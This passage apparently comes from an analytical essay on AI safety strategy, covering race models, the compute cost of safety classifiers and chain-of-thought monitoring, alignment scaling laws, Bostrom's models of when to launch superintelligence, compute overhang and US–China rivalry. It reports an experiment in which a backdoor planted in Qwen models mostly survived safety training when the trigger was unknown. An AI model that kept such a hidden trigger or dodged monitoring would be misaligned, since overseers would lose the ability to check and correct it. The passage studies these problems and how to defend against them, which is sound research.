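Any safety improvement lowers the risk from companies that are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't use it to go faster. Companies that currently hold back for safety's sake are more likely to use a small improvement to increase performance, and only a very large one is sure to make their systems safer. This is a problem for the slower programmes, since OpenAI and Anthropic both say they hold back.

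The extended race model gives a more hopeful result. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, the balance becomes s = µ/(enk). If safety slows teams half as much, they choose twice the level of safety, up to the maximum of 1, because giving up a unit of safety gains them only half as much speed. The models differ because in Trager's, a discovery can make it worthwhile to build more dangerous systems. Which model fits better depends on the discovery. A cheap way to screen requests may persuade a company to sell a model that it would otherwise have kept back, but a method that shows why a model is dangerous doesn't encourage the company to sell it.

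### The measured cost of safety

Anthropic cut the extra computation its screening classifiers require from 23.7% in the first version to about 1% in the next. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes how small classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that need more computation. The system refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

Such averages can hide a large tax on some customers. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with safeguards that pass queries on certain dangerous topics to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, they take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* acknowledges that the safeguards blocked almost all biology queries at launch, so the tax on biologists was close to the maximum. The release may also illustrate Trager's worry, because Anthropic thought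 the model could cause serious damage without safeguards, and having them allowed the company to sell a more powerful system.

OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). That is twice the overhead that Leike had thought might be prohibitive.

Making a model's reasoning easier to check also takes more computing and slightly reduces capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) measured this by comparing large models that reason briefly with smaller ones that reason for longer. The smaller models can be almost as capable, and a monitor can judge their behaviour better because they write out more of their reasoning.

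Researchers can sometimes avoid most of the performance loss from safety work by intervening earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial text about AI behaviour to pretraining data, with only a marginal effect on general ability. It also recommends that safety researchers fit their methods into developers' existing procedures, because developers are more likely to adopt methods that are easy to add. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but the measurements don't support the word "inevitably".

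These are mostly costs for one model at one time. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how the effort required changes as models grow, and describes it as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model and a is a constant. If α is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model. In an analysis of earlier data on small text classifiers, the computing needed to bring successful attacks below 10% grew with an exponent of about 0.60. At that rate, a model ten times larger requires four times as much effort, or 40% as much in proportion to its size.

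Canale then trained open Qwen models with between half a billion and 72 billion weights. Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every size. The exponent was 0.48 for correcting risky attitudes that the models expressed and 0.89 for correcting flattery of users, though the flattery estimate was too uncertain to show whether the problem becomes relatively easier in larger models. Canale also planted a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular trigger sets off. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed it if the trigger was known, but safety training without that knowledge failed to remove it at four of the five sizes.

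This last result supports ARC's concern about faults that ordinary training cannot reach. Canale also proves that, in the long run, the problem with the largest exponent determines the total effort, and that results from small models tend to underestimate what large ones will require. So a low tax on screening requests is weak evidence of how much effort it takes to remove a hidden goal. None of the models was a frontier model, and Canale makes no claim about those.

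### Routes to influence

A frontier lab could adopt a slower programme's method. For this to help, the method has to be ready in time, work on the models that companies actually build, and add little enough overhead that they will use it. ARC is aiming for an overhead of 100%, which is five times what OpenAI accepted for its monitoring. A company might accept that after a serious accident or if the law required it, but probably not otherwise. LawZero expects its method not to reduce performance, although it hasn't yet tested this at scale.

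A programme could also supply a check on other developers' systems, as LawZero's guardrail and ARIA's original gatekeeper were meant to do. If such a check were compulsory in the race example, and nobody could run an AI with a safety level below 0.6, the fast team's score would fall to 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The slow team would win with 0.5, and the risk would drop from 70% to 10%. A compulsory check requires a test that can measure safety and an authority that can enforce the result on everyone, because a check that only careful companies use puts them at a disadvantage.

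The people who build the check must also keep up with the systems it is for, which depends partly on money. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year as chips and algorithms improve. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in two years. A programme of LawZero's size could afford that, but by then frontier labs would have moved on to much larger models.

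ARC presents its work as a backup in case current methods fail, to which Christiano gives a 20–30% chance. Several other things then have to go right. People must notice the failure before a disaster, stop using the failed methods, and have a backup that is nearly ready. If the chance of failure is 25%, the chance that people notice and stop in time is 50%, and the chance that the backup works is 10%, it would save the situation in about one case in 80:

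0.25 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.25%

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a backup is worth much more if somebody is also working on ways to notice trouble and stop.

Finally, research could persuade governments to slow every developer at once. The evidence would have to convince officials who expect to lose money or military power by slowing down, and those officials would need a way to check that others complied. A tested alternative could help, because a dangerous method is easier to prohibit when another method offers most of its benefits. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal along these lines from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal would slow research, force frontier labs to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

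In the race model, extra teams usually increase the danger, and more openness can too. The proposal therefore depends on its limit on speed, because without it the other two measures might make the race worse. Even with the slowdown, change would feel fast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, write that the economy would still roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

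### Lives lost by waiting

Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the race model, has since made the case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay would lead to more deaths. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

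His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 more years to live on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, life expectancy rises when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

This calculation shows only when average life expectancy would rise, not whether people should accept the risk. By the same arithmetic, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would raise the average if it gave the rest 1,400 years. The result also depends on AI ending ageing, and Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond human ability might not achieve that. If life expectancy rose from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

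Bostrom's next model allows for research that makes a launch safer over time:

best delay = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁))

Suppose that launching today has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that the yearly death rate is 1/40 before a successful launch and 1/1,400 after it. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about four years, and the risk at launch is 3%.

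Anyone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions therefore has a strong reason to fund faster safety research. LawZero, ARC and Safeguarded AI don't stop anyone else from building AI, so their work adds no deaths in this calculation. The objection applies mainly to the halt that MIRI wants, and whether it holds there depends on the risk. If launching today were 99% likely to kill everyone and research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait under the formula would be about 35 years.

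The model counts only the interests of people who are alive now. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that this is not the view he would endorse all things considered. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so anyone who gives them weight should accept a longer delay. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would also make a longer delay more acceptable. Bostrom calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, waiting 50 years could lead to no more deaths than waiting ten does now.

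Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to progress fastest in the weeks and months after the finished system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he would save most of the delay for that period. This agrees with Anthropic's argument that safety research needs frontier models. But researchers can use a pause of a few months well only if they already have methods to try, and the kind of mathematics ARC does takes years. If Bostrom is right about when to pause, researchers have a reason to start the slow work early.

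He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, since the leading companies are only months apart. He worries more about a pause imposed by governments, which might come too early and leave people unwilling to stop again later. It might also exempt military projects and so move the work to places with less oversight.

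### Computing that piles up

A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, companies might keep buying them, and researchers might keep finding better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues put recent yearly growth at 1.5 times for the computing that a dollar buys, 2.5 times for investment and 3 times for the efficiency of algorithms. Together these multiply what developers can do with their computers by about

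1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

a year, which they round down to 10. After a two-year ban on large training runs, a developer could thus start a run about 100 times as large, in effect, as any before it. Without the ban, the industry would have reached that level in smaller steps and had a chance to learn from each.

The jump would be smaller if the pause also slowed the other kinds of growth. If investment stayed at its old level, two years of better chips and algorithms would multiply effective computing by about 20. If research on algorithms stopped too, effective computing would grow by a factor of little more than 2. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would cover computing facilities and algorithms as well as training, which largely answers this objection but requires much more intrusive enforcement. A milder rule could limit how much training runs grow each year after the pause. If a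 government restricted only training, companies would probably keep buying chips to run their existing models, and a large stock of computing would build up.

### Rivals who will not wait

Many people in the United States argue that slowing down would give China the lead. The race model supports part of this argument, since a careful team that stops competing doesn't make its rival any safer. But a country can overestimate its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that in the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might soon have hundreds. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

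A country that is behind may also have little reason to take reckless risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that such a country will not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the lagging country is not very capable. In those cases, the leader has room for some delay. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, earlier work by the same group found that a wider gap makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. The stricter controls on chip exports to China that Amodei wants would widen the gap, but they might also increase enmity, which could make the race more dangerous.

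Each side would give up less under a limited agreement than under a permanent ban. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Without inspection, each would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The slower programmes could help by publishing methods for controlling AI that either country can use, since neither gains from losing control of its own systems. A method that takes few resources would spread most easily, but each country might still use the resources it saves to move faster, as in Trager's model.

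### AI that does the slow research itself

AI systems already write much of the frontier labs' code and prove difficult theorems, so they may soon do safety research far faster than people can. ARIA cancelled part of its programme because general models were acquiring the skills it had planned to pay for. A donor might conclude that ten years of human work now is worth less than a few months of AI work later.

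AI systems that speed up safety research will also speed up capability research. Suppose a safety problem requires ten years of work and the dangerous system is five years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the safety work will take one year, but the dangerous system will be six months away. Waiting for automation helps only if AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, or if companies agree to use it for safety first. Anthropic's planned 14-day waiting period for new models is a small step toward the second condition.

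Some safety work is easy to automate because a computer can check the results, as it can for ARIA's proofs and ARC's estimators. Deciding which safety problem matters, or whether a definition of harm leaves something out, is much harder to automate because no program can score the answer. Zvi reported in November 2026 that scores on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which tests judgement about AI safety research, have been declining over time once a shortcut is removed, and that some OpenAI models do worse than chance. He adds that the models' answers may just reflect a different standard of good research from that of the people who wrote the test.

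That ambiguity matters because if people and AI systems disagree about which research is promising, somebody has to decide whom to trust, and the AI may be the system whose goals are in doubt. Human researchers can prepare for this by turning vague worries into problems with answers that others can check. LawZero's conditions for an honest Predictor and ARC's contest with sampling are early attempts to do this. They would give a future AI researcher something definite to work on and people a way to tell whether it had succeeded.
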